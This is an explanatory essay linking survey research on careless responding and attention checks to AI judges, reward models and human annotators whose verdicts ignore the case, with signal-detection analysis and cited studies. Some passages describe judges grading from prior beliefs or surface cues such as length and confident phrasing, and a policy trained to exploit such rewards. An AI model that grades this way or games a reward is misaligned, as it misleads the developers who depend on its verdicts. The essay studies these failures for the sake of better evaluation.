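# Detecting whether AI judges and human annotators attend to the case before them

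## Survey respondents who do not read, and the judges used in AI

AI developers collect very large numbers of verdicts on what their systems produce, such as whether an answer is correct, which of two replies is better, or whether a summary matches its source. These verdicts come from judges. A judge may be a paid person, a language model prompted to grade, or a model trained to output a score. A case is everything the judge has to assess on one occasion: the question, one or more responses, and any accompanying image, document or list of grading criteria.

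A verdict is useful only if it depends on the case, but some verdicts come from the judge's expectations instead. A grader who knows that a system usually gets its sums right may mark the next sum correct without checking it, and will usually be right. Such a verdict is prior-driven, meaning that it would have been the same whatever the relevant evidence in the case had been. Accuracy on ordinary cases does not reveal this problem, because good expectations produce accurate verdicts there. The errors are concentrated in unusual cases, which tend to be the ones the developer most wanted someone to examine.

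Survey researchers have faced a version of this problem for decades. Some people fill in questionnaires without reading them, and many of their answers look like anyone else's. Psychologists have developed a theory of why this happens and tools for detecting it.

### How people answer a survey question

A person who properly answers a survey question such as "How satisfied are you with your job?" goes through four steps, which *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys* (Shamon and Berning, 2020) lists as comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. The person works out what the question means, recalls relevant facts (the pay, the boss, last week), combines them into an opinion, and finds the option on the scale that fits it.

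Repeating those steps across a hundred questions, often for no reward, is a lot of work, and the psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that many people stop doing it properly. He called this satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for an acceptable answer to save effort instead of working out the best one. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, distinguishes a weak form from a strong form. In weak satisficing, the respondent still goes through all four steps but does each poorly, searching memory superficially and choosing an option hastily. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips retrieval and judgment, glances at the question, and picks an answer that will look reasonable. The wording may suggest one. If it doesn't, the respondent can agree with any statement in the question, choose the middle of the scale, say "don't know", or pick at random. Krosnick treats careful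 answering and strong satisficing as the ends of a continuum, with most lapses somewhere between.

Most of the evidence an AI judge needs is in the case rather than in memory, so the equivalent of a survey respondent who doesn't search their memory is a judge that doesn't consult the case. The rest of the analogy needs more care, because a language model does not get bored and "saving effort" may not describe what it does.

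According to Krosnick, respondents are more likely to satisfice when the task is harder, and less likely when they have more ability and motivation. Obscure wording, hard recall, a fast interviewer and distractions all make the task harder. Ability includes practice at thinking about the topic. Motivation depends on whether the topic matters to the respondent, whether the survey seems useful, and how tired the respondent is.

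The evidence for ability is better than the evidence for motivation. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, used a 1980 national interview survey in which about 470 American adults rated the importance of thirteen qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all thirteen the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. Less educated respondents varied their ratings less, as the theory predicts. Parents, who presumably cared more about the subject, varied theirs no more than people without children. Krosnick and Alwin concede that the measure is crude, because a person may sincerely think all thirteen qualities extremely important. Still, removing the people with the flattest ratings changed the results considerably. The correlation between valuing a child's self-direction and valuing conformity strengthened from −.12 in the full sample to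 as much as −.47, much closer to what earlier studies had found by making parents rank the qualities.

Order effects show a similar pattern. People are more likely to choose options near the top of a list when they read it themselves, and usually more likely to choose the last options when an interviewer reads it aloud. Krosnick attributes both effects to weak satisficing, in which respondents take the first option that seems good enough and the way the list is presented determines which option they consider first. The effects are generally stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills, but they were no stronger among people who thought the topic unimportant, which is another result that the motivational part of the theory doesn't easily explain.

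Krosnick describes an experiment that bears directly on AI judges. Researchers gave people the options "agree" and "disagree" without a question, and told them to guess which answer the experimenter had in mind. People guessed "agree" much more often. They favored one answer even with no content to consider, and someone who doesn't read a real question could fall back on the same preference.

### Careless responding and how common it is

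Ward and Meade (2023), in *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, use the term "careless responding" for people who fail to read a survey item or to give it enough attention, so that their answers may not reflect what they think. Some researchers reserve the term for people who skip comprehension, while others apply it when a respondent skips any of the four steps in answering a question. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, describe it as an extreme form of satisficing, in which the respondent has stopped trying to answer thoughtfully. They also distinguish it from social desirability, the habit of giving answers that make one look good, which still involves reading the question.

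Researchers look for careless respondents in several ways:

- Planted questions have one right answer that any reader would give, such as "I work 14 months in a year" or an instruction to select "slightly agree".
- Response-time screens flag people who answer faster than they could have read.
- Pattern statistics pick out long runs of the same answer, or answers that vary too little across unrelated questions.
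- Consistency checks compare answers to items that ought to agree with each other.
- Self-reports simply ask people, at the end, how much attention they paid.

Estimates of how many people respond carelessly vary widely. Among the psychology studies that Shamon and Berning collect, Johnson found 3.5% in 2005, Kurtz and Parrish 10.6% in 2001, Kam and Meyer 16.8% in 2015, and Oppenheimer and colleagues 46% in 2009. Differences in samples and methods both contribute to the gap. The 3.5% covers people who chose the same option over and over in a long web questionnaire, a blatant form of carelessness. The 46% comes from an instructional manipulation check, a question whose instructions tell the respondent to answer in an unusual way, and many people who read questions skip the instructions.

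Estimates also vary widely within a single field. *Careless responding in crowdsourced alcohol research* (Jones, Earnest and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 studies that had recruited paid participants over the internet and estimated that 11.7% of participants responded carelessly, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6% to 16.5%. In one of the studies, researchers asked 812 people when they had last flown to Mars and flagged four of them. In another, researchers gave 1,010 people four attention questions and four checks on the integrity of their answers, and flagged 446. Rates were higher in studies that used more check items and in studies that recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks.

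Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025) report in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* that 5% to 15% of respondents to ordinary surveys are notably careless, and that far more may lapse for part of a questionnaire. Some respondents are careless even under supervision. When Ertuna and colleagues gave a paper questionnaire to 1,112 Turkish university students in class, with a research assistant in the room, 126 of them (11.33%) failed a single item that told them to mark "Neutral". Around one in ten is a fair starting guess for an ordinary survey, but not for people who grade AI outputs, whose tasks, pay and supervision are different, and still less for models.

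### The respondent who infers the rest

Some careless people answer at random, and their answers average near the middle of the scale. Bowling and colleagues give the example of job satisfaction rated from 1 to 7. Most people are satisfied and score well above 4, but careless people as a group average near 4, so the survey understates how satisfied the workforce is.

Schmitt and Stults (1985), in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, described a different kind of respondent, who reads a few items, infers what the rest are about, and answers them all the same way. Their example is a student evaluating a teacher on a five-point scale. The student decides that the teacher is above average and marks 4 for every item, including the reversed ones, which criticise the teacher. The student has a real opinion and reports it accurately on every item except the reversed ones.

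Schmitt and Stults tested how many respondents would have to ignore negative wording to spoil a study. They simulated 400 respondents answering 30 items, of which 4, 8 or 12 were negatively worded, and made 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the respondents ignore the wording. They then ran a factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together. Psychologists use it to work out how many distinct traits a questionnaire measures. With 5% careless respondents, the damage was slight. With 10%, the negative items began to form their own group, as if they measured a separate trait, though no such trait existed. At 15% and above, all the negative items fell into that group. The pattern was the same for all three real questionnaires on whose statistics they based the simulations.

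The simulation showed what could happen, but Schmitt and Stults said they had not observed anyone doing it. Later data fit their account. When Ertuna and colleagues ranked the 36 items of their scale by how much the careless students distorted them, all six reversed items were among the ten most distorted. The careless students also differed systematically from the attentive ones, in a way that suggested a habit of agreeing rather than random marking.

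Of the respondents described in the survey literature, the one who answers from an early expectation most resembles a judge whose verdicts come from its priors. Both form the expectation from a few items or from long experience with similar cases. Their answers are coherent and mostly correct, so a search for randomness will miss them. Reversed items expose this kind of respondent because the right answers contradict the expectation. Without those items, the respondent would appear to have answered the questionnaire carefully.

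### LLM judges, reward models and human annotators

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to return a verdict. The prompt may ask for a score for one response, say from 1 to 10, or for a pairwise choice, in which the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either format can include a rubric, which is a set of written criteria the judge must apply, or a reference answer, which the judge must treat as correct and grade the response against. The judge may ignore either addition. For example, a judge that can already answer a history question may grade from its own answer without consulting the reference, and nobody will notice until the two answers disagree.

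LLM judges do much of the scoring on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They are now also used in decisions about people's work. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) mention in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an AI reviewer to the panels that assess submitted papers, with mixed results.

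Their own experiment used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Four LLM judges rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. If the verdict follows the rubric, the five ratings should largely predict it. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratings left 26.2% of the variation in verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 70.8% unexplained when the model wrote out its reasoning first and as much as 90.5% when it did not. Ratings on most pairs of criteria also had correlations above 0.93, so a response the judge rated well for style nearly always did well for safety too.

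These models are old by the standard of late 2026, and the result can be interpreted in more than one way. A verdict that departs from the rubric may still rest on the case, if the judge weighed a real feature of it that the five criteria leave out. The high correlations may partly reflect that good answers tend to be good in several ways. But a judge would produce the same correlations if it formed one overall impression and chose all five scores to match, which is nearly what the student with the column of 4s did.

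As a result, people trust the ranking too much. Arena-Hard Auto converts its verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into one number per player. After the conversion, a simple model based on the five criteria fitted the results almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998), and the disorder in the underlying verdicts was no longer visible. Feuer and colleagues conclude that such rankings can be largely noise while looking precise. Noise is arguably a milder problem than bias, since more data would average some of it out. If a judge had a fixed preference for a certain style, rerunning the benchmark would give the same ranking each time, but the ranking would reflect that preference instead of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

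A reward model is a model that developers train to give a response a numerical score, written *r*(*x*, *y*) for a prompt *x* and a response *y*. The training data usually consist of pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the one a judge preferred. A common method sets the predicted probability that *y*₁ beats *y*₂ to

σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)),

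and adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the labels. Developers then use the scores in two main ways. They can generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, or they can train another model, by reinforcement learning, to produce responses that score well.

A judge that neglects the case before it makes benchmark results inaccurate, but when it serves as the reward model in reinforcement learning, it also changes how the trained model behaves. Suppose the score depended only on the response *y* and not on the prompt *x*, so that *r*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*y*) for some function *g*. The same response would then earn the highest score for every prompt, and training would push the model towards producing it whatever the user had asked. Real reward models are nowhere near that bad, and developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the original model. But if confident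 phrasing raises the score whether or not the content is right, training will still push the model towards confident phrasing.

Human annotators, most of them paid, compare, rate and label AI outputs. Researchers use their choices to train reward models and as the standard for testing LLM judges. Careless annotation can therefore affect both, and how much harm it does depends heavily on how the careless annotators choose. Suppose attentive annotators prefer the shorter of two answers 55% of the time, and one annotator in ten does not read. If the careless annotators choose at random, the longer answer wins 0.9 × 45% + 5% = 45.5% of comparisons, so the shorter answer still wins more often, but by a smaller margin. If they always choose the longer answer, it wins 0.9 × 45% + 10% = 50.5%, and a reward model that fits those labels will score it higher even though attentive annotators prefer the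 shorter one.

Comparing one judge with another may not reveal inattention. Bowling and colleagues warn that when two questionnaires contain similar amounts of careless responding, this shared carelessness can inflate the correlation between them. Developers who validate an LLM judge by its agreement with human annotators run the same risk. If the annotators and the model both favour the longer answer without checking it, their agreement goes up.

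## What it means for a judge to attend to a case

A judge attends to a piece of evidence if changing that evidence in a way that matters would have changed the verdict. This definition doesn't rest on agreement, because two judges can agree more often without either reading the case. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a summary matches a company's annual report. Both state that profits fell, and the judge answers "accurate". If the report had stated that profits rose, a judge that attends to it would have answered "inaccurate". If only the company's postal address had been different, the answer should have stayed the same.

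Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, use a definition of this kind for judges that look at images. They count a verdict as grounded to the extent that changing the image, with the text fixed, changes the verdict, and they also turn this definition into a numerical score. Because the definition concerns only how verdicts respond to cases, it applies equally to people, prompted language models and reward models. It has to be applied to each piece of evidence separately, because a judge can attend closely to a response and not at all to the reference answer. It also allows for degrees, since a judge may follow the evidence in most cases but not all, and a reward model's score may move a little without changing which response wins.

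A single verdict can't show whether the judge attended to the case, because the judge could answer "accurate" either way. It is easier to observe whether the judge is usually right, where a model's internal attention goes, or whether the judge repeats its verdicts, but none of these is the same as attending to the case.

### Accuracy and sensitivity

Suppose two judges grade the same 100 responses, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. Judge A calls every response good. Judge B reads them and is right about 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones.

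| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses called good | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Bad responses called good | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Expected accuracy if half the responses were bad | 50% | 90% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 0 | 2.56 |

The last row comes from signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists developed to study perception. It treats a judge as forming an impression of each case, somewhere on a scale from bad to good, and answering "good" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions that good and bad cases make, in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

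*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½(z(*H*) + z(*F*)).

Here *H* is the hit rate, the share of good responses that the judge calls good, and *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of bad responses that it calls good. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.1) ≈ −1.28. Judge B has a *d*′ of about 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. Any judge with equal rates has a *d*′ of zero, whether the rates are 50% or 99.9%. Judge A's rates are both 100%, where z is infinite, but its *d*′ can be taken as zero, the limit as equal rates approach 100%.

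Researchers usually correct rates of 0% and 100% by adding a half to each count and one to each total. On a set as unbalanced as this one, the correction is misleading. It changes judge A's rates to 90.5/91 and 10.5/11, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.85 to a judge that reads nothing. With equal numbers of good and bad responses, *d*′ would be zero, which is one reason to test judges on balanced sets. The formula for *d*′ also assumes that impressions of good and bad cases follow normal curves of equal spread. For judges that return scores, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't require that assumption. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one.

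Accuracy can also fall when sensitivity does not. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks the recommending system had supposedly made. With no account, the models wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations. With a detailed account, they rejected 60% and their accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, but their sensitivity (*d*′) went from 2.42 to 2.66. They could still tell good recommendations from bad ones but needed less doubt to reject one. The remedy for this kind of shift in criterion is to adjust how much doubt the judge needs before it rejects, whereas low sensitivity calls for a more capable model. However, the models caught at least 99% of the errors in every condition, so a modest change in sensitivity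 would have been hard to see.

A judge can still have a high *d*′ without attending to the case. If good responses tend to be longer, a judge that only measures length will have a positive *d*′. Khanbayov and Kurban make the same point about image benchmarks, where the answer that fits the picture is usually also the more fluent one.

The opposite case is a judge that reads everything carefully and always reports the reverse of what it finds. Its accuracy is zero, but its verdicts depend completely on the evidence. Khanbayov and Kurban use this judge, together with one that ignores the image and can have any accuracy, to prove that accuracy sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on grounding.

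Some real models come close to the contrary judge. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six openly available models before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, asking them whether German texts were by a person or an AI. After that training, Qwen3 8B had a *d*′ as low as −1.30 on newspaper articles, and Gemma 3 12B reached −1.09 on chat messages. Most of the trained models took long words and nouns in the chats as signs of AI, when they were actually signs of a human writer.

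Laubrock calculated these figures from the probabilities the models gave to "human" and "AI". The answers themselves hardly varied. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The probabilities show that the model responded to the text, though in the wrong direction, while the answers alone would suggest that it ignored the text. The result of a test for attention can therefore depend on which of the judge's outputs the test uses.

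### Attention weights and consistency

In a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, "attention" has a technical meaning. Each layer updates its representation of a word by mixing in information from other words, and the attention weights set how much each one contributes. A large weight on the evidence shows that the model drew information from it, but not what later layers did with that information.

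Models often attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), the deeper layers of models that answer questions about images gave more weight to the relevant region than to the rest of the picture, whether or not the answer was right. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports much the same for models that read text from images. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models on questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X was false. All ten gave X more attention, on average, when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine.

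A better test is to remove the evidence and see whether the answer changes, which shows whether the model depends on it. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) trained a model to direct its attention to the relevant parts of images, then tested separately whether the model used them. The test hid the relevant region in 1,000 examples and, for comparison, a region of the same size and shape elsewhere. Hiding the evidence turned more right answers into wrong ones, while hiding the other region had little effect.

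Consistency is no better a guide, since judge A would repeat every verdict perfectly. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 60 pairs of differently worded responses that met the same requirements, and showed each pair in both orders. In 58 pairs the model chose the same position both times, so its choices were consistent but unrelated to the content. A judge that attends to the case may well waver when two responses are close.

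### Four ways a verdict can fail to follow the evidence

In a variation of the company report example, the judge answers "accurate" even though profits fell according to the report and rose according to the summary. At least four things could have gone wrong, and each needs a different remedy.

- The judge never read the passage. A person skipped it, software cut the document short, or a model that had to open the file itself didn't do so. The remedy is to make sure that the evidence reaches the judge, with shorter cases, a check that the whole file arrived, and enough paid time for people to read it.
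- The judge read the passage but didn't understand it, perhaps because the accounts show losses as figures in brackets. This calls for a more capable judge or a clearer presentation.
- The judge understood the passage, but a prior belief outweighed it. It "knew" that the company was profitable. Here the judge needs instructions or training to put the supplied document first when the two conflict.
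- Another cue took the place of the evidence. The summary was long and confident, and the judge went by that. The remedy is to train and test the judge on cases where the cue and the right verdict disagree.

Clearer presentation can help a lot. In the restaurant study, the customer reviews used as evidence did not at first name the restaurant, and this was the stated reason for about 60% of the models' wrongful rejections. When Chen and colleagues added the restaurant's name to each review, that reason disappeared and the odds of a wrongful rejection fell to about a third. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the stated reason was that no review confirmed a requirement. In nearly all the others, it was a review taken as evidence against the restaurant.

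In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of prior belief by replacing the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asking thirteen models whether a response matched the reference supplied. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The models' most common error was rejecting a response that did match. When the new reference agreed with what a judge already believed, accuracy barely fell, so the judges could make the comparison, but their beliefs interfered with it. A firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. The newer GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on conflicts between reference and belief but did not try it.

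Khanbayov and Kurban cite two findings on substitute cues. Zou and colleagues found that judges of image descriptions prefer the more informative of two answers even when it contradicts the image. Tiwari and colleagues found that reward models for step-by-step reasoning respond to fluency more than to valid logic. Training on correct labels may not be enough to prevent this. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data, the model got better at detecting AI writing in newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgments of chat messages became worse than chance. The features that mark AI writing in news apparently mark human writing in chats, so a judge needs training cases from more than one kind of text.

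The verdict alone doesn't reveal which failure occurred. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) studies errors by two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When a model called a red traffic light green, for example, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal states) tested whether those states favoured "red" over other colours in the right part of the image. The paper estimates that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Steering the models' attention towards the right object corrected these errors about twice as often as the other errors. If judges are similar, better perception would fix only a minority of their mistakes. Failure to use available evidence would also fit with the judges that can answer a question correctly but still grade other people's answers to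 it wrongly.

However, both models are small, and the questions concerned only colour, material and shape. A model may also encode information without understanding it. In Laubrock's study, a classifier that only counted words separated human from AI texts at least as well as probes of the models' internal states. A probe can pick up information that was already in the input and that the model never computed.

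The developer can run a cruder check without access to the model's internals by asking the judge what the report states about profits. A wrong answer points to a problem with reading or comprehension, and a right one suggests that a belief or another cue decided the verdict.

### Whether a good judge should use priors

Attending doesn't require a judge to have no expectations. One could go further and argue that expectations are part of good judging, so that a test which counts every prior-driven verdict as a failure would penalise the best judges. The argument runs as follows:

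1. A judge should return the verdict that is most likely to be right.
2. How often similar responses have been good is evidence about whether this one is good.
3. So the judge should combine that rate with what it finds in the case.
4. If the rate is lopsided enough and the case is hard enough to read, the combination favours the same verdict whatever the judge finds.
5. So the best available verdict is sometimes prior-driven.

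Bayes' rule supports this, since it multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding would be if the response were good than if it were bad. If 90 of 100 responses are good, the prior odds are 9 to 1. Suppose the judge's reading is right 80% of the time and it finds a flaw. It is four times as likely to find one in a bad response as in a good one, so the odds fall to 9 to 4, and the response still has a 69% chance of being good. The judge will be right 90% of the time if it always answers "good" but only 80% of the time if it follows its reading, so it would be unfair to call it careless for always answering "good".

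A judge who weighs evidence this way still responds when the evidence is strong. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that a response is good, and its reading is right 99% of the time. If it then finds a flaw, the chance that the response is good drops to about 8%. Unless the judge starts out certain, strong enough evidence will change its verdict, so a judge that approves a response with an unmistakable error is not weighing the evidence. The sensible test therefore uses clear errors and, where possible, records scores or probabilities, which can show a fall from 90% to 69% even when the verdict stays the same.

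The first premise is also open to doubt. If approving a bad response does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one, a 31% chance that the response is bad is enough to reject it. And the most likely verdict isn't always the most useful thing for a judge to report. Suppose three judges, whose readings are each 80% reliable and whose mistakes are independent, all find a flaw. Together their readings lower the odds that the response is good from 9 to 1 to 9 to 64, which is a 12% chance. But if each judge first combines its own reading with the prior and reports only the likeliest verdict, all three will answer "good", and the developer will never learn about the flaw. The judges would be more useful if they reported their readings, because the developer already knows that 90% of responses are good and can count that prior once at the end.

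Laubrock tested how well models weigh a prior by telling them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI. Going from 20% to 80% should raise an ideal observer's log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, about 2.77, for every text. Before assistant training, the models' log-odds moved by only 6% to 51% of that amount. Afterwards, five of the six models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Their log-odds had become more extreme in general, so part of this may be general overconfidence, not a special reliance on priors. The stated share mainly shifted the criterion and changed *d*′ by only 0.14 on average, which supports treating a judge's leaning and its sensitivity separately.

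Some tasks leave less room for priors. When a judge grades against a reference answer, its own view of the facts doesn't matter. If the developer wants the truth, it is reasonable for the judge to resist a false reference, but it should do so by reporting the conflict. Marking a matching response "incorrect" wrongly tells the developer that the response departs from the reference. The judges in Lee and colleagues' experiment could only answer "correct" or "incorrect", so the results don't show whether they would have flagged the problem if they could.

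### Whether models satisfice

Krosnick's theory is that people give poor survey answers to save effort. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, argues that the theory also helps explain how language models label text. Li had three Llama models classify 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, then reordered the options or asked which contributions a paper did not make. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, and the largest model was the most stable. For the rarer categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts' were unreliable by these tests. The models behaved like a survey respondent who picks whatever answer looks acceptable.

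The cause is probably different. Li limited the models to a single token of output, roughly one word. A standard model like these does the same amount of computation for that token whether or not the abstract influences it, so ignoring the abstract doesn't save any. More likely, the models learned a shortcut. Training strengthens whatever produces the right output, so if a superficial cue is enough in most training examples, training does little to teach the model anything better. In Li's data, 79% of the papers belonged to one category, "new finding", so a model that habitually chose it would usually be right.

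Models that write out their reasoning are a harder case, because they can vary how much they write. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models puzzles in which two of several variables determined an outcome. When there were few variables, the models mostly tested the pairs one by one. As the number grew, they shifted towards using each observation to rule out many pairs at once, except in puzzles where this gained little. The researchers had not rewarded the models for saving computation, and interpret the shift as a sensible use of limited resources, which is close to what Simon meant by satisficing. But a model could also have learned in training which method suits which size of puzzle, without weighing how much computation each method needs as it works.

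Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, favour that second interpretation. They ran two OpenAI models at low, medium and high "reasoning effort". The models wrote more on harder problems, just as people take longer over them. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the harder arithmetic problems drew longer reasoning. The effort setting hardly changed the length of reasoning on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on other tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training already fixed how the models divide their effort. The evidence is limited, since both models come from one family and the statistical tests were inconclusive.

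If models satisficed as people do, we might also expect them to tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, notes that this habit shifts people's answers by around 10%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises Braun's results as showing that models asked similar questions in English leaned towards "no". Its own experiments found strong leanings in both directions, depending on the model. Fixed leanings that vary from model to model look more like products of training than like a shared tendency to avoid effort.

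The two explanations also imply different remedies. A respondent who is saving effort should do better when asked to think carefully. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before grading, its loss on the science questions with randomly swapped references grew from 48.7 points to 66.2, though the same request reduced the loss when the false references were plausible. Training seems to matter more. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the random swaps, while a version trained to reason at length lost 13.8. That version also writes more, so the comparison doesn't fully separate training from effort. Still, developers have better reason to change a model's training than to prompt it to think carefully. For people, better pay, shorter sessions and more interesting tasks remain sensible remedies.

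## Planted questions with known answers

Researchers plant cases whose right verdicts they already know, because a verdict on an ordinary case doesn't show whether the judge read it. A wrong verdict on a planted case is a sign of inattention if someone who hadn't read the case would probably get it wrong. Survey researchers have planted questions since at least the 1980s, and the share of people who fail them depends heavily on the kind of question.

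### Bogus items, instructed items and hidden instructions

A bogus item looks like the other statements in a questionnaire but has only one possible answer. Shamon and Berning give the example "I was born on February 30th", from a 1989 study. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, mention the question of whether someone has ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. Attentive people sometimes say yes to such questions as a joke. Shamon and Berning therefore used a duller statement, "I was born before 1920", which they could check against the age each person gave elsewhere.

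An instructed-response item is an instruction to mark a particular answer, such as "choose option 2". It requires only two of the four steps in answering a survey question, comprehension and response, because the respondent has nothing to recall or weigh.

An instructional manipulation check hides an instruction in a paragraph that most people expect to be routine. The paragraph might appear above a question about which sports people play, and it tells them to ignore the question and click on the title of the page instead. Anyone who skips the paragraph and ticks "tennis" fails the check.

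Shamon and Berning put two planted items and two hidden instructions into one online survey about earnings. In a commercial German panel whose members received €1 for taking part, between 6% and 10% failed each planted item, but 69% missed an instruction to enter "0" as the earnings of a facility manager, and more than 80% missed an instruction above the last of ten similar tasks. Among 212 unpaid volunteers, one person failed a planted item, while 55% and 68% missed the two instructions. Almost all the volunteers would therefore count as attentive if judged by the planted items, but fewer than half would if judged by either instruction.

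The likely explanation is that people skip text they think they don't need. By the tenth task, respondents had seen much the same instructions nine times. Similarly, a person who grades AI outputs all day with one rubric could easily miss a change to it. Shamon and Berning conclude that hidden instructions are a poor way to identify careless respondents, and that researchers should put anything important in the question itself.

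### Whether people who fail a check answer other questions worse

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced the hidden-instruction format and tested whether it predicts careless answers elsewhere. They began with a paper version at Stanford University. Of 336 students who were considering a degree in psychology, and so had some reason to care, 17.5% failed. Of 87 students with no such plans, 28.7% failed. Of 57 students with no such plans who were supervised, 14.0% failed.

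In Study 1, 213 people at New York University answered two questions adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. One asked them to imagine being on the beach on a hot day and to state the most they would pay for a soda that a companion offered to fetch. Some people read that the soda would come from a run-down grocery store, others that it would come from a fancy resort. People usually offer more when the seller is a resort, even though the soda is the same. The other question asked how likely they were to attend a football game in freezing weather. Some read that they had paid a lot for the ticket, others that a friend had given it to them for free. The two versions of each question differ by only a few words, so a person who skims may miss the difference. The manipulation check came after both questions, and 46% failed it.

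In Study 2, 144 people answered the same questions, but the check came first and anyone who failed had to repeat it until they passed. Fifty failed at first, of whom 35 passed on the second try, and no one needed more than five tries. The average prices were as follows.

| | Soda from resort | Soda from grocery store |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, passed the check | $3.04 | $2.05 |
| Study 1, failed the check | $2.43 | $3.05 |
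| Study 2, passed at once | $2.96 | $2.02 |
| Study 2, failed at first | $3.23 | $2.13 |

In Study 1, the soda's source had a significant effect only among people who had passed, not across the whole sample. The football question produced a weaker version of the same pattern. On a nine-point scale, people who passed rated their chance of going at 7.75 with a paid ticket and 6.93 with a free one (p = .06), while those who failed rated it at 7.15 and 6.93. People who failed also finished sooner, in an average of 153 seconds compared with 191 for those who passed, and their answers to the reversed items on a personality scale were less consistent with their other answers. But they reported being just as motivated as everyone else, so asking people how hard they tried would not have identified them.

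Study 1 has a statistical weakness. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, and the direct test of that difference was not significant for either question. Oppenheimer and colleagues attribute this to the erratic prices given by people who failed, which had more than seven times the variance of the others' prices. That is plausible, since careless people would give erratic prices.

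Study 2 also counts against the rival explanation that people who fail such checks simply don't care where a soda comes from. Once the people who had failed at first had read the instructions, they valued the resort's soda more highly, as the others did, and answered the reversed items just as consistently. Study 2 had no group that failed and then carried on, so the comparison has to be with Study 1. Being sent back may also have warned people to be careful from then on. Either way, a small intervention could change how carefully they answered. Oppenheimer and colleagues recommend putting the check early and making people retry, which improves the data without losing anyone.

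### Objections to attention checks

One objection is that a single item measures attention at a single moment. In Hauser and colleagues' surveys of about 1,200 workers on Mechanical Turk, more than 93% passed a manipulation check. The researchers analysed only those workers, and many of them still took shortcuts. When "the government" was the first answer to a question about who should provide housing, 49% chose it, but only 36% did when it was the last. On a question about the courts, 58% answered "don't know" when the question offered that option, and nobody did when it didn't. The political scientist Adam Berinsky and colleagues had already argued that people can pass a check and still satisfice to some extent, which fits Krosnick's view of satisficing as a continuum.

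Researchers usually respond by planting several items in different places. A person may fail one item because of a brief lapse, but probably wasn't reading if they fail them all. The number of items needed depends on how rare a failure the researcher wants to detect.

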